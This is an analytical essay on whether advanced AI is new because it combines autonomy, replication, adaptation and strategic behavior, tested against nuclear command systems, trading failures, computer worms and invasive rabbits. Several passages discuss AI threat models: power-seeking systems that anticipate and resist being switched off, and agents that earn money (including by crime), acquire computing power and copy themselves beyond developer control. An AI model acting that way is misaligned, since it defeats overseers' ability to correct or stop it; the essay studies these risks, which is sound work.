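# Is AI new because it combines autonomy, replication, adaptation and strategic behavior?

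## The claim and the four properties it combines

The combination claim is the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differs from all earlier technology because it combines autonomy, replication, adaptation and strategic behavior in one system. Its proponents concede that none of these properties is new. Automated weapons fire without a human decision, computer worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by copying themselves) replicate, pathogens evolve resistance to drugs, and companies and states plan against their rivals. But they argue that no earlier technology combined all four, so the fairly tolerable outcomes of the earlier cases are a poor guide to AI.

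The record matters because people forecast from it. In their 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the writer Bhaskar give the skeptic's argument that humanity has coped so far, so "why should this time be different?" This argument relies on a reference class, the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate to predict a new case, and the choice of class is open to dispute. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects that they conclude AI is continuous with past technologies from the premise that its impacts arrive gradually. The objection seems fair, since a thing can arrive slowly and still be of a new kind, but it doesn't settle whether AI is.

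### Tool or agent

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, has argued for several years that AI is new because it combines these four properties. At a London festival in September 2023, he described AI as "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" and contrasted it with the atom bomb, because a human decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). He later stopped calling AI a tool. In an interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said the printing press and the bomb are tools because their owners decide what to print and which cities to destroy, whereas AI is an agent. In his January 2026 speech at Davos, he compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

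Critics object to this claim in two ways. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, denies that AI is an agent because agency requires forethought, intention and the ability to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct, and current machines have none of these. Other critics accept that AI acts without a human but reply that machines have done so for a long time. Weber (2021) provides an example they could use in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, a Computer History Museum piece that predates Harari's festival remark. It describes a breakfast cereal harvested by semi-autonomous combines and processed in factories that draw on 300 years of industrial automation.

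Margaryan's objection matters a good deal for moral responsibility but less for containment. Whether a system has intentions in the full human sense does not settle whether a person decided each thing it did. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoids this difficulty by using a predictive standard. A system counts as a planner if its behavior is close enough to planning that an observer can predict it correctly by treating the system as a planner.

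The appeal to history is harder for Harari to answer. Knives, printing presses and bombs are easy comparisons because they do nothing until somebody uses them. A sea mine that waits for a ship would be a harder one. He gives a partial answer in a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024). He says a coffee machine that follows a pre-programmed routine is "just an automatic machine", but it becomes AI when it studies its owner for weeks, makes an espresso before anyone presses a button, and then invents a drink of its own.

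This answer changes the claim from saying that AI is new because it makes decisions to saying that it is new because it both makes decisions and learns. At Davos, Harari added that AI can lie and manipulate, and *Artificial Intelligence*, his short essay on his book *Nexus*, also stresses the release of millions of non-human agents. The combination claim uses this growing list of properties to answer the critics. On this view, machines have long acted on their own, but none of them could also copy itself, learn its way around obstacles and anticipate the people trying to stop it.

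### The four properties

*Autonomy* is acting over a stretch of time without a human deciding each step. It is easy to confuse with automation, which also runs without a human directing it. But a pre-programmed coffee machine repeats steps that a designer chose in advance, while an autonomous system starts from a goal or a set of limits and works out the steps in response to what it meets. A thermostat also responds to what it meets, but by a single rule that a person wrote, so it belongs at the very bottom of the scale of autonomy. The line between automation and autonomy is blurry, and it probably can't be made sharp.

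*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) shows how a language model can be autonomous in this sense. The researchers connected models to a program that let them act on a computer. The program gave the model a written goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action available. The model wrote its next action, and the program carried it out and added the action and its outcome to the text the model read before choosing again. The model chose the steps, but a person supplied the goal, and in many cases an overseer reviewed actions with side effects before they ran. A system can therefore be autonomous while supervised and pursuing a goal someone else set.

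*Replication* is making working copies of oneself that can make further copies. Gutenberg's press, Harari's example, could copy the Bible, but the copies could not print more Bibles. Similarly, an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could be on a million computers without ever having replicated, because people made the copies. The distinction affects how fast numbers grow. A press that prints 100 books a day has made 2,000 after twenty days, while a single replicator that doubles every day has become 2<sup>20</sup>, or a little over a million. It also affects who can stop the growth, since people stop copying when they lose interest or the law forbids it. Replicators still depend on their surroundings. A worm needs other people's computers and a large AI model needs costly chips, so they can keep doubling only while more of these are available.

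*Adaptation* means changing behavior or makeup in response to obstacles. It can happen by selection over generations, as when an antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and the resistant ones multiply, even though no individual bacterium has learned anything. It can also happen by learning within one lifetime, as when a rat that fell ill from a bait avoids that bait afterwards. A phone does not adapt when engineers send it a security patch, nor does an AI model when a company replaces it with a better one, because people made those changes. But a model with fixed parameters may still adapt during a task by switching approaches when one fails.

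*Strategic behavior* is choosing actions in light of how other agents will respond, including by concealment or bargaining. A bluff at cards is strategic, even though it may be very simple. A hurricane is enormously complex but not strategic, because its track does not depend on where the emergency services expect it to go. Carlsmith makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but is not trying to spread. Strategic behavior can also be limited in scope. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, planned its moves using a model that covered only the game and did not include the possibility that someone might switch the program off.

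### Earlier versions of the claim

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, attributed the novelty of robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines almost entirely to replication. Their shared danger, he wrote, is that they can copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once", while one robot can become many. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require only knowledge. One sentence also brings in adaptation by anticipating an intelligent robot that makes evolved copies of itself.

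Joy knew of the obvious counterexample, because he had spent much of the previous 25 years working on computer networks, where messages can multiply out of control. He wrote that such replication could at worst disable a machine or take down a network, while the newer kind could do substantial damage in the physical world. Anyone who rests novelty on a single property will have to explain why earlier things with that property don't count. Joy's explanation was that the earlier replicators lacked physical reach. People who make the combination claim also argue that earlier replicators lacked something, but they name different missing properties.

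Carlsmith's report emphasizes planning and strategy. It concerns systems with three features. They have advanced capabilities, which means they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, which means they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. And they have strategic awareness, which means their models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a human could. Strategic awareness is therefore narrower than strategic behavior, and AlphaGo lacks it.

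Carlsmith does not require self-modification, learning after deployment or self-copying, though he remarks that people can edit and duplicate artificial systems much more easily than brains. In a footnote, he grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than nuclear contamination because they spread actively, but he says they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. He focuses on power-seeking because AI that does not seek power may do a lot of harm but will not resist when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became catastrophic. His argument implies that one property can change how well the barriers against harm from the others work.

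The closest relative of the combination claim is the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation, which Kinniment and colleagues defined by four abilities. A system has it to the extent that it can, on its own:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into additional computing power;
- set up its parameters and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
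- recognize when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The team deliberately left escape from the developer's control off the list, so that the threshold would still be informative if someone leaked or stole the model. Their own 2023 agents were far from reaching the threshold, but they worried that the risks of a system above it would be very hard to bound. An assessor would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years, when they could earn money to make more copies, improve themselves and perhaps train successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do significant harm at that scale.

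Suleyman and Bhaskar also name four features, but theirs are asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy. Only autonomy is on both lists, and they qualify it by saying that the technologies are increasingly autonomous "in some respects". Hyper-evolution refers to how fast a field improves, mostly through the work of the people in it. They attribute the features to a cluster of technologies centered on AI and synthetic biology, with robotics and quantum computing around them, rather than to any single system. Containment, in their demanding sense, is the ability to monitor, curtail, control and possibly close down a technology. A technology that spread everywhere could fail that test even if it did only modest harm.

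| | Autonomy | Replication | Adaptation | Strategic behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Implied for robots | Central | Mentioned once | Absent |
| Carlsmith | Required | Not required | Not required | Required, in a strong form |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Required | Required | Required | Only among the possible harms |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | In some respects | Absent | Of the field, mostly by people | Absent |

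None of the four works uses all four properties as its criterion. The full claim combines elements of their different versions, and support for one version does not automatically extend to the full claim.

### The argument

With the properties defined, the reasoning from novelty to doubt about the record runs as follows.

1. Each of the four properties has precedents, and barriers kept the harm from those precedents limited.
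2. No earlier artifact had all four properties.
3. Advanced AI has, or will have, all four in one system.
4. The barriers held because each precedent lacked the other properties.

Therefore the record of the precedents does not support expecting that people will contain AI.

A barrier here is whatever limited an artifact, such as an off switch, a patch or a law. An artifact is a thing that people made on purpose, as opposed to a wild organism, a person or a group of people. The conclusion removes only one reason for confidence that AI will stay under control. It does not predict that AI will escape control, and it does not affect other reasons for confidence, such as those from tests of AI systems or the design of safeguards.

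The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because a new combination of properties doesn't by itself make past experience uninformative. The smartphone was the first device to combine a telephone, a camera and a satellite receiver, and people still treated experience with cameras as informative. For the argument to hold, the barriers must have succeeded because the missing properties were absent. Suppose that programmers stop a worm by closing the one security hole it uses. If the worm had been able to find another hole, the patch would have failed, so the barrier did depend on a lack of adaptation. Suppose instead that the damage stayed small because the victims had backups. A more adaptable worm might have infected more machines, but the backups would have worked just as well. Premise 4 could thus be true of some barriers but not others, and we can determine which only by examining the history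 of each case.

The term "one system" in premise 3 is ambiguous. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested each consisted of a language model and a separate program that executed its choices, and Carlsmith allows an advanced system to consist of many smaller ones interacting. Both uses are reasonable. But if the system also includes the staff who run the software, it is a company that uses AI, and companies planned against rivals and opened branches long before computers. The premise's phrase "has, or will have" also combines an observation with a forecast, and evidence about present models bears directly only on the observation.

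Premise 2 can mean at least three things. Taken literally, it means that AI is the first *artifact* with all four properties. This version is the easiest to defend, since wild animals and human institutions are not counterexamples. Organisms that people have bred or engineered are possible counterexamples. Carlsmith mentions them as non-human agents that humans already know how to create, but adds that they cannot learn, plan or communicate as humans do. A more serious problem is that it is not obvious why being deliberately made should make a thing harder to contain. It may make it easier, because people can control much of the process that produces an AI system, whereas chimpanzees, as Carlsmith observes, played no part in the evolution of humans.

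On a broader reading, AI is the first *entity not made of humans* to have the combination. Harari suggested something like this in his Davos speech. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he said that the law treats a corporation as a person but human executives, shareholders or trustees really make its decisions, while an AI could run a corporation without any of them. Carlsmith also classes nations and corporations as "human", because human abilities constrain them and human values guide them. This reading therefore excludes companies and states because they depend on humans, which is relevant to containment. But it doesn't exclude animals. A rat acts alone, breeds, learns and takes some account of what other animals will do. The claim holds only if strategic behavior means something more advanced than a rat's, closer to Carlsmith's strategic awareness, and then the novelty comes more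 from the level of that one property than from the combination of all four.

The remaining interpretation is that animals and human groups have had all four properties, but AI is the first to have them at this speed and scale. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. These are speeds of components, and they don't show how much faster an AI would plan or act. The number of copies is perhaps the better argument, since a company cannot duplicate its best employee overnight. But a difference in speed and scale is a difference of degree, so the record of companies and states would still be evidence about AI. That evidence would be weaker to the extent that regulators and rivals succeeded only because they had years to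 react.

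## Autonomy in automated weapons and trading systems

Premise 1 of the argument holds that each property has precedents and that barriers limited their harm. Autonomy is a good first test of this premise because armed forces and financial firms have long let machines make decisions that people would make too slowly or might be killed before they could make. Four cases are documented well enough to examine: a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation, American air-defense batteries, and two episodes of computerized trading. For each, it helps to ask which actions the machine could take alone, for how long, and who had set its goal.

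### Perimeter

Soviet planners in the 1970s feared that a surprise nuclear strike would kill the people who could order retaliation and leave the surviving missiles useless. Part of their answer was Perimeter, a backup system for delivering the launch order, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the procedure for using it roughly as follows.

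1. In peacetime the launch equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the political and military leaders can send a "preliminary command" that brings the equipment into working condition.
2. This command also authorizes a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if nuclear explosions have occurred and the post has lost both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff.
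3. If those conditions hold, the reserve post can order a launch by way of special command missiles.
4. The command missiles transmit the order directly to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

The sources disagree about who or what decides at step 3. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, described a machine that forms the order itself once its sensors register explosions and a break in communications. A small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was automatic. His main example was an exercise on November 13, 1984, in which a rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then fired. The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence about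 how the system would decide to use it, because the General Staff had activated the system at the start.

Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, had given a different account a month earlier. He said that he and his subordinates designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two of his superiors approved it. He said Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, and it "was never realized". Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) print this interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* as a summary Hines wrote from notes, and they concede that their interview records are imperfect.

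Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who helped to build Perimeter, also described a system that left the final launch decision to people. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* relays his account from Wired. Officials had to switch the system on, and it would then look for signs of an explosion and try to contact the leaders. Only if it couldn't reach them would authority to launch pass to the crew in the bunker. Podvig cites Soviet documents which suggest that planners in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which would be switched on in a crisis with a warning to the adversary. The documents also suggest that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated that way.

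A human decision at step 3 seems more likely than not. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Podvig relies on Yarynich's book for much of the procedure. He also says nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew would have. The system's present state is uncertain too. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on procurement records for a bunker in the Urals. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig agrees that the bunker has been upgraded but says Russia never deactivated the system. He sees no sign that the basic principles have changed.

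### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, the system's computers classify what the radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen, while coded radio signals prompt friendly planes to identify themselves. Early on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery had wrongly identified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to British findings reported by The Register (2004). In early April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

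A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes of the Patriot's friendly fire in Iraq. The identification signals worked very badly, as they had in many training exercises, and the batteries had poor links to other radars. The Army also operated the Patriot in a "largely automatic" way and had trained crews to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also become less skilled at following other air traffic because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

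In SpaceNews's summary, the task force found that the Patriot had too much autonomy. Yet people seem to have taken part in both shootings. US Central Command found that the crew who hit the Tornado "fired in perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The AI Incident Database, which holds a copy of The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the Navy jet as shot down "upon approval to fire", though it is unclear how much judgment that approval involved. By a strict definition, then, the Patriot had little autonomy over firing, but it had more in practice because a crew with a few moments, a poor view of the sky and instructions to trust the computer has little basis for overruling it.

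How bad this record looks depends on what the losses are measured against. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but two of the eleven targets that Patriots engaged were friendly. The second rate is a better measure of how far to trust the machine's judgment when it identifies a threat.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then regained most of the loss. Two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and identified the main trigger as one mutual fund's computerized sale of E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). The fund sold 75,000 contracts, worth about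 $4.1 billion, on a day when prices were already falling and buyers were scarce.

The regulators' report explains why the fund's sale went so quickly. The fund set its program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, with some orders entered by hand, had taken more than five hours.

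At 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, after the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the contract rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically as a precaution, which protected the firms but removed buyers and sellers from the market. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, canceled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from earlier levels.

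Waddell & Reed, widely reported to be the seller, disputed that its orders were disruptive, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on earlier days. The crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning. Each program had a narrow task set by a person, and the harm arose from the programs' effects on one another. An inspector checking each program's autonomy separately would probably have found nothing alarming.

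### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had a malfunction in its automated router, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that in July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop once an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested the function.

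When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion, and it lost more than $460 million.

People had several chances to prevent or stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop any orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Then, to try to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that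 were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

### What limited the harm

| | What the machine did without a person deciding each step | For how long | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Relayed the launch order; perhaps also gave it | During a crisis, after activation | Soviet leaders |
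| Patriot | Tracked and classified targets and guided interceptors; its control over firing varied | Minutes at most per target | The US Army |
| The fund's selling program | Chose the timing and size of orders | About 20 minutes | The fund |
| Knight's router | Divided orders and sent them to exchanges | The trading day; 45 minutes in the malfunction | Knight and its customers |

All of these machines acted within limits that people had set in advance, and none could extend those limits. Knight's router could send millions of bad orders, but it could not open an account with another broker or install itself on another server. The fault spread from one server to eight only because Knight's staff spread it. An AI agent that could acquire servers for itself would differ because it could extend its own limits.

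A narrow scope limits the kinds of harm a machine can do but not the amount. Perimeter's scope was a single order, but that order could have killed many millions of people. Having few machines also helped, because the people in charge knew where each one was and could switch it off. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in Iraq, and Knight had eight servers. Knight's case suggests that switching machines off limits harm only as quickly as somebody decides to do it. Nothing in the router ensured that it would stop after 45 minutes rather than 90, so the size of the loss was partly a matter of luck.

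The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was more dependable because it did not rely on anyone noticing the problem. The exchange also controlled it, so no trading program could override it. Canceling trades afterward undid some of the damage, whereas a missile strike cannot be reversed. But the timing was fortunate, because a crash just before the market closed would have left less time for prices to recover that day.

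Perimeter had a different kind of barrier, a requirement for physical evidence. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported several American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Under the procedure Podvig describes, an alarm could at most have led to the preliminary command, after which the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war, and it was lucky that a skeptical officer was on duty, but the design did not depend on him alone.

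The research organization RAND treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. Perimeter has launched nothing by mistake in about forty years, but that record does little to rule out an accident. If the chance of an accidental launch were 1 percent a year, the chance of forty years without one would be 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67 percent. Even at 7 percent a year, it would be about 5 percent. The record is even weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the system can order a launch only after a preliminary command, and a year in which nobody activated it tested very little. According to Podvig, the designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but forty years without one is too short a period to confirm that they succeeded.

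## Replication in computer worms and invasive species

Knight Capital and the Patriot's operators had few enough machines to keep track of each one. Replication removes that advantage, because copies multiply without anyone building more and spread to places nobody chose. A cleanup that misses a few may have to start again. Computer worms and invasive species are well-documented precedents, and people have had much more success against the worms.

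### The arithmetic of copying

The harm from a replicator depends on how many copies there eventually are, and the size of the initial release often has little effect on that number. If the copies double every *d* seconds, one copy becomes 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> copies after *t* seconds. The harm from most other hazards depends on the amount released. For example, if a tanker spills twice as much oil, the damage is very roughly twice as large.

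The SQL Slammer worm spread through Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 1,024 in 85 seconds, after ten doublings. It would take a little over 16 doublings, or roughly 2 minutes and 20 seconds, to reach 75,000, about the number the researchers counted. If the worm's author had released 1,000 copies instead of one, the worm would have reached that number only 85 seconds sooner. At the pace of Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 37 minutes, the same 16 doublings would have taken ten hours.

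Real growth slows as hosts run out. Slammer tried internet addresses at random, so once it had infected half of the vulnerable machines, half of the attempts that would earlier have succeeded reached machines that already had it. In the logistic model, the number of new infections per second is *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of infected machines, *K* is the number of vulnerable ones and *r* is the initial growth rate per infected machine. The factor 1 − *N*/*K* is close to 1 at the start, when growth is exponential, and falls to zero when every vulnerable machine has the worm.

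For Slammer, *r* is about 0.08 per second, and the model predicts that the worm would infect 90 percent of 75,000 machines in just under three minutes. The real worm took closer to ten minutes because its copies sent so much traffic that they competed with one another for bandwidth. So the number of available hosts limits the harm, and the growth rate determines how long people have to respond before the worm reaches that limit.

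### Four worms

Robert T. Morris wrote the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the internet because he wanted to prove that a program could spread across it, according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* He released it on the evening of November 2, 1988. The network had just over 60,000 computers, but *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that only two types of machine running certain versions of Unix were vulnerable. eWeek's figure is that 10 percent of the network was infected, or about 6,000 machines, which fits the "several thousand" in *The internet worm*, an analysis of the program's code. The worm damaged no files, but it kept reinfecting machines that already had it, until some were too busy running copies to do anything else.

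Programmers at Berkeley published a temporary fix in under 12 hours and patches for all the flaws that evening. But many sites had disconnected from the network to quarantine themselves, which slowed the spread of the fixes because they traveled over the same network as the worm.

Slammer spread too fast for a response like that. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues point out that this did nothing to limit the number of infections because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused led to canceled flights and failed cash machines. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against fast worms must be automatic. The five-second trading pause that stopped the fall in futures prices during the Flash Crash was also automatic.

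WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, carried destructive instructions. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) judge that they may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Both used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. WannaCry, apparently an attempt to raise money for North Korea, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 systems in roughly seven hours. It was written to stop encrypting files if a certain gibberish web address was live, and a security researcher largely ended the attack by registering that address for a small fee. It is not publicly known why the attackers included this kill switch, though Halstead and Righetti describe it as accidental.

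NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that also spread to companies elsewhere, including some in Russia. It infected perhaps 670,000 systems, about three-quarters of them in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one backup server in Ghana was not infected because of a local blackout.

| | Systems infected | Patch available before the attack? | What mainly limited the spread |
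|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Several thousand | No | Few vulnerable types of machine; fixes within about a day |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | Yes, for about six months | Ran out of vulnerable machines |
| WannaCry (2017) | About 230,000 | Yes, for one to two months | The kill switch |
| NotPetya (2017) | About 670,000 | Yes, for just over three months | The attackers' focus on Ukraine |

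Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya $3 billion to $10 billion, and they favor the upper end for NotPetya. These figures are rough. The best evidence on NotPetya is a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and estimated another $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. The upper figure for WannaCry assumes that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya, so it is not an independent estimate.

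Their worst case is more interesting, because it shows how much depended on the attackers' choices and mistakes. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours. Without the kill switch or any patches, constant doubling would have taken it to all 400 million or so vulnerable computers in about 13 more hours, with damage of almost $4 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject that number, for three reasons:

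- growth would have slowed substantially once the worm had infected a third to a half of the vulnerable machines;
- defenders would have used the extra time to patch machines or take them offline;
- a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest costs it less.

They also compared their estimates with scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, which imply losses of $85 billion to $193 billion, and estimated a worst case on the order of $100 billion. If that is right, the actual damage was between a hundredth and a tenth of what similar worms could have done in 2017. An attacker's mistake limited the damage, so the lower figure is a poor basis for predicting that the next attack will also be limited.

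All four worms also had a more systematic weakness, which was that each carried a fixed set of ways into a machine and could not look for others when those stopped working. Scientific American likewise says that worms before AI could only follow their designer's instructions. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that patching the predetermined flaws could therefore halt a traditional worm. But a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. In three of the four cases, a patch existed before the attack, and the worm still found tens or hundreds of thousands of machines without it.

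### Rabbits in Australia

Australia's rabbits doubled far more slowly than any of these worms, but people still haven't eradicated them. The first five arrived in Sydney in 1788, and the news station KVIA reports at least 90 more importations over the next 70 years. Most of these rabbits were domestic, and their descendants either died out or stayed near where they were released. On Christmas Day 1859, 24 rabbits arrived in Melbourne for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted to hunt them. His family in England had sent a mix of domestic and wild rabbits.

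Within three years Austin's rabbits numbered in the thousands. If that means about 3,000, they had doubled seven times, or about once every five months. Rabbits then spread across the continent at about 100 kilometers a year, the fastest colonization on record for an introduced mammal. In 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, tested whether Australia's rabbit invasion began with one shipment. They sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Fifty-seven of the mainland rabbits belonged to a single genetic group that stretched across the continent and had partly wild ancestry. The other five came from in and around Sydney and descended from separate introductions that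 had never spread far.

The researchers argue that the invasion began when a variety better suited to life in the wild arrived. The rival explanation is that farmers had changed the land by creating pasture and killing predators. If that were enough, many of the older local populations should have expanded too, and they didn't. Rabbits also became pests in New Zealand and Tasmania only decades after people first brought them there, despite very different conditions. The evidence for a single origin is strong, but the evidence that wild ancestry was the cause is weaker, since the new rabbits may have needed the new pastures as well.

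By 1858, people had brought rabbits to Australia some 90 times over 70 years, with little apparent harm. A forecast that rabbits would remain harmless would still have been badly wrong, because the next rabbits differed from the earlier ones in a way that affected their spread. Proponents of the combination claim expect forecasts about AI to fail in the same way. But the rabbit forecast would have failed without a new combination of all four properties. A hardier version of a familiar replicator seems to have been enough, perhaps along with a favorable landscape.

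The case also qualifies the rule that the size of a release hardly matters. A few animals can easily die out through bad luck, so releasing more of them, or releasing them more often, makes a population more likely to survive. Repeated releases also raise the chance that one will include a variety that thrives. For organisms, the number of releases can therefore determine whether growth starts, even if the growth rate matters most afterward.

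### The tens rule

The best-known estimate of how often introductions turn out like Austin's is the tens rule, which Williamson and Brown proposed in 1986. It says that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself, meaning that it maintains a population without human help, and that about one in ten of those becomes a pest. That makes about one pest for every 100 introductions, which would suggest that most replicators fail without anybody having to contain them.

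Later research has mostly found higher rates. According to NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), the original rule came from small samples of species in a few places in Britain and Australia. In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) found success rates of about 50 percent at each step, which would mean that one in four introduced vertebrates spreads. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) compiled data on 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants and found that on average 17 to 25 percent of established plants do harm, with rates as low as 7.2 percent on some mainlands and as high as 33 percent on tropical islands. Jeschke and Pyšek proposed a rate of 25 percent for plants and invertebrates, according to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*.

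Two biases complicate these comparisons. Failed introductions often go unrecorded, which inflates the success rate. Species also take time to spread, which makes a recent sample look safer than it is. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. They found that 5.3 percent had established themselves in the wild, compared with 31 percent of those introduced more than 80 years earlier. The older plants may have differed in other ways, but much of the gap probably reflects time. A short record of harmless introductions is therefore weak evidence that even those species will remain harmless.

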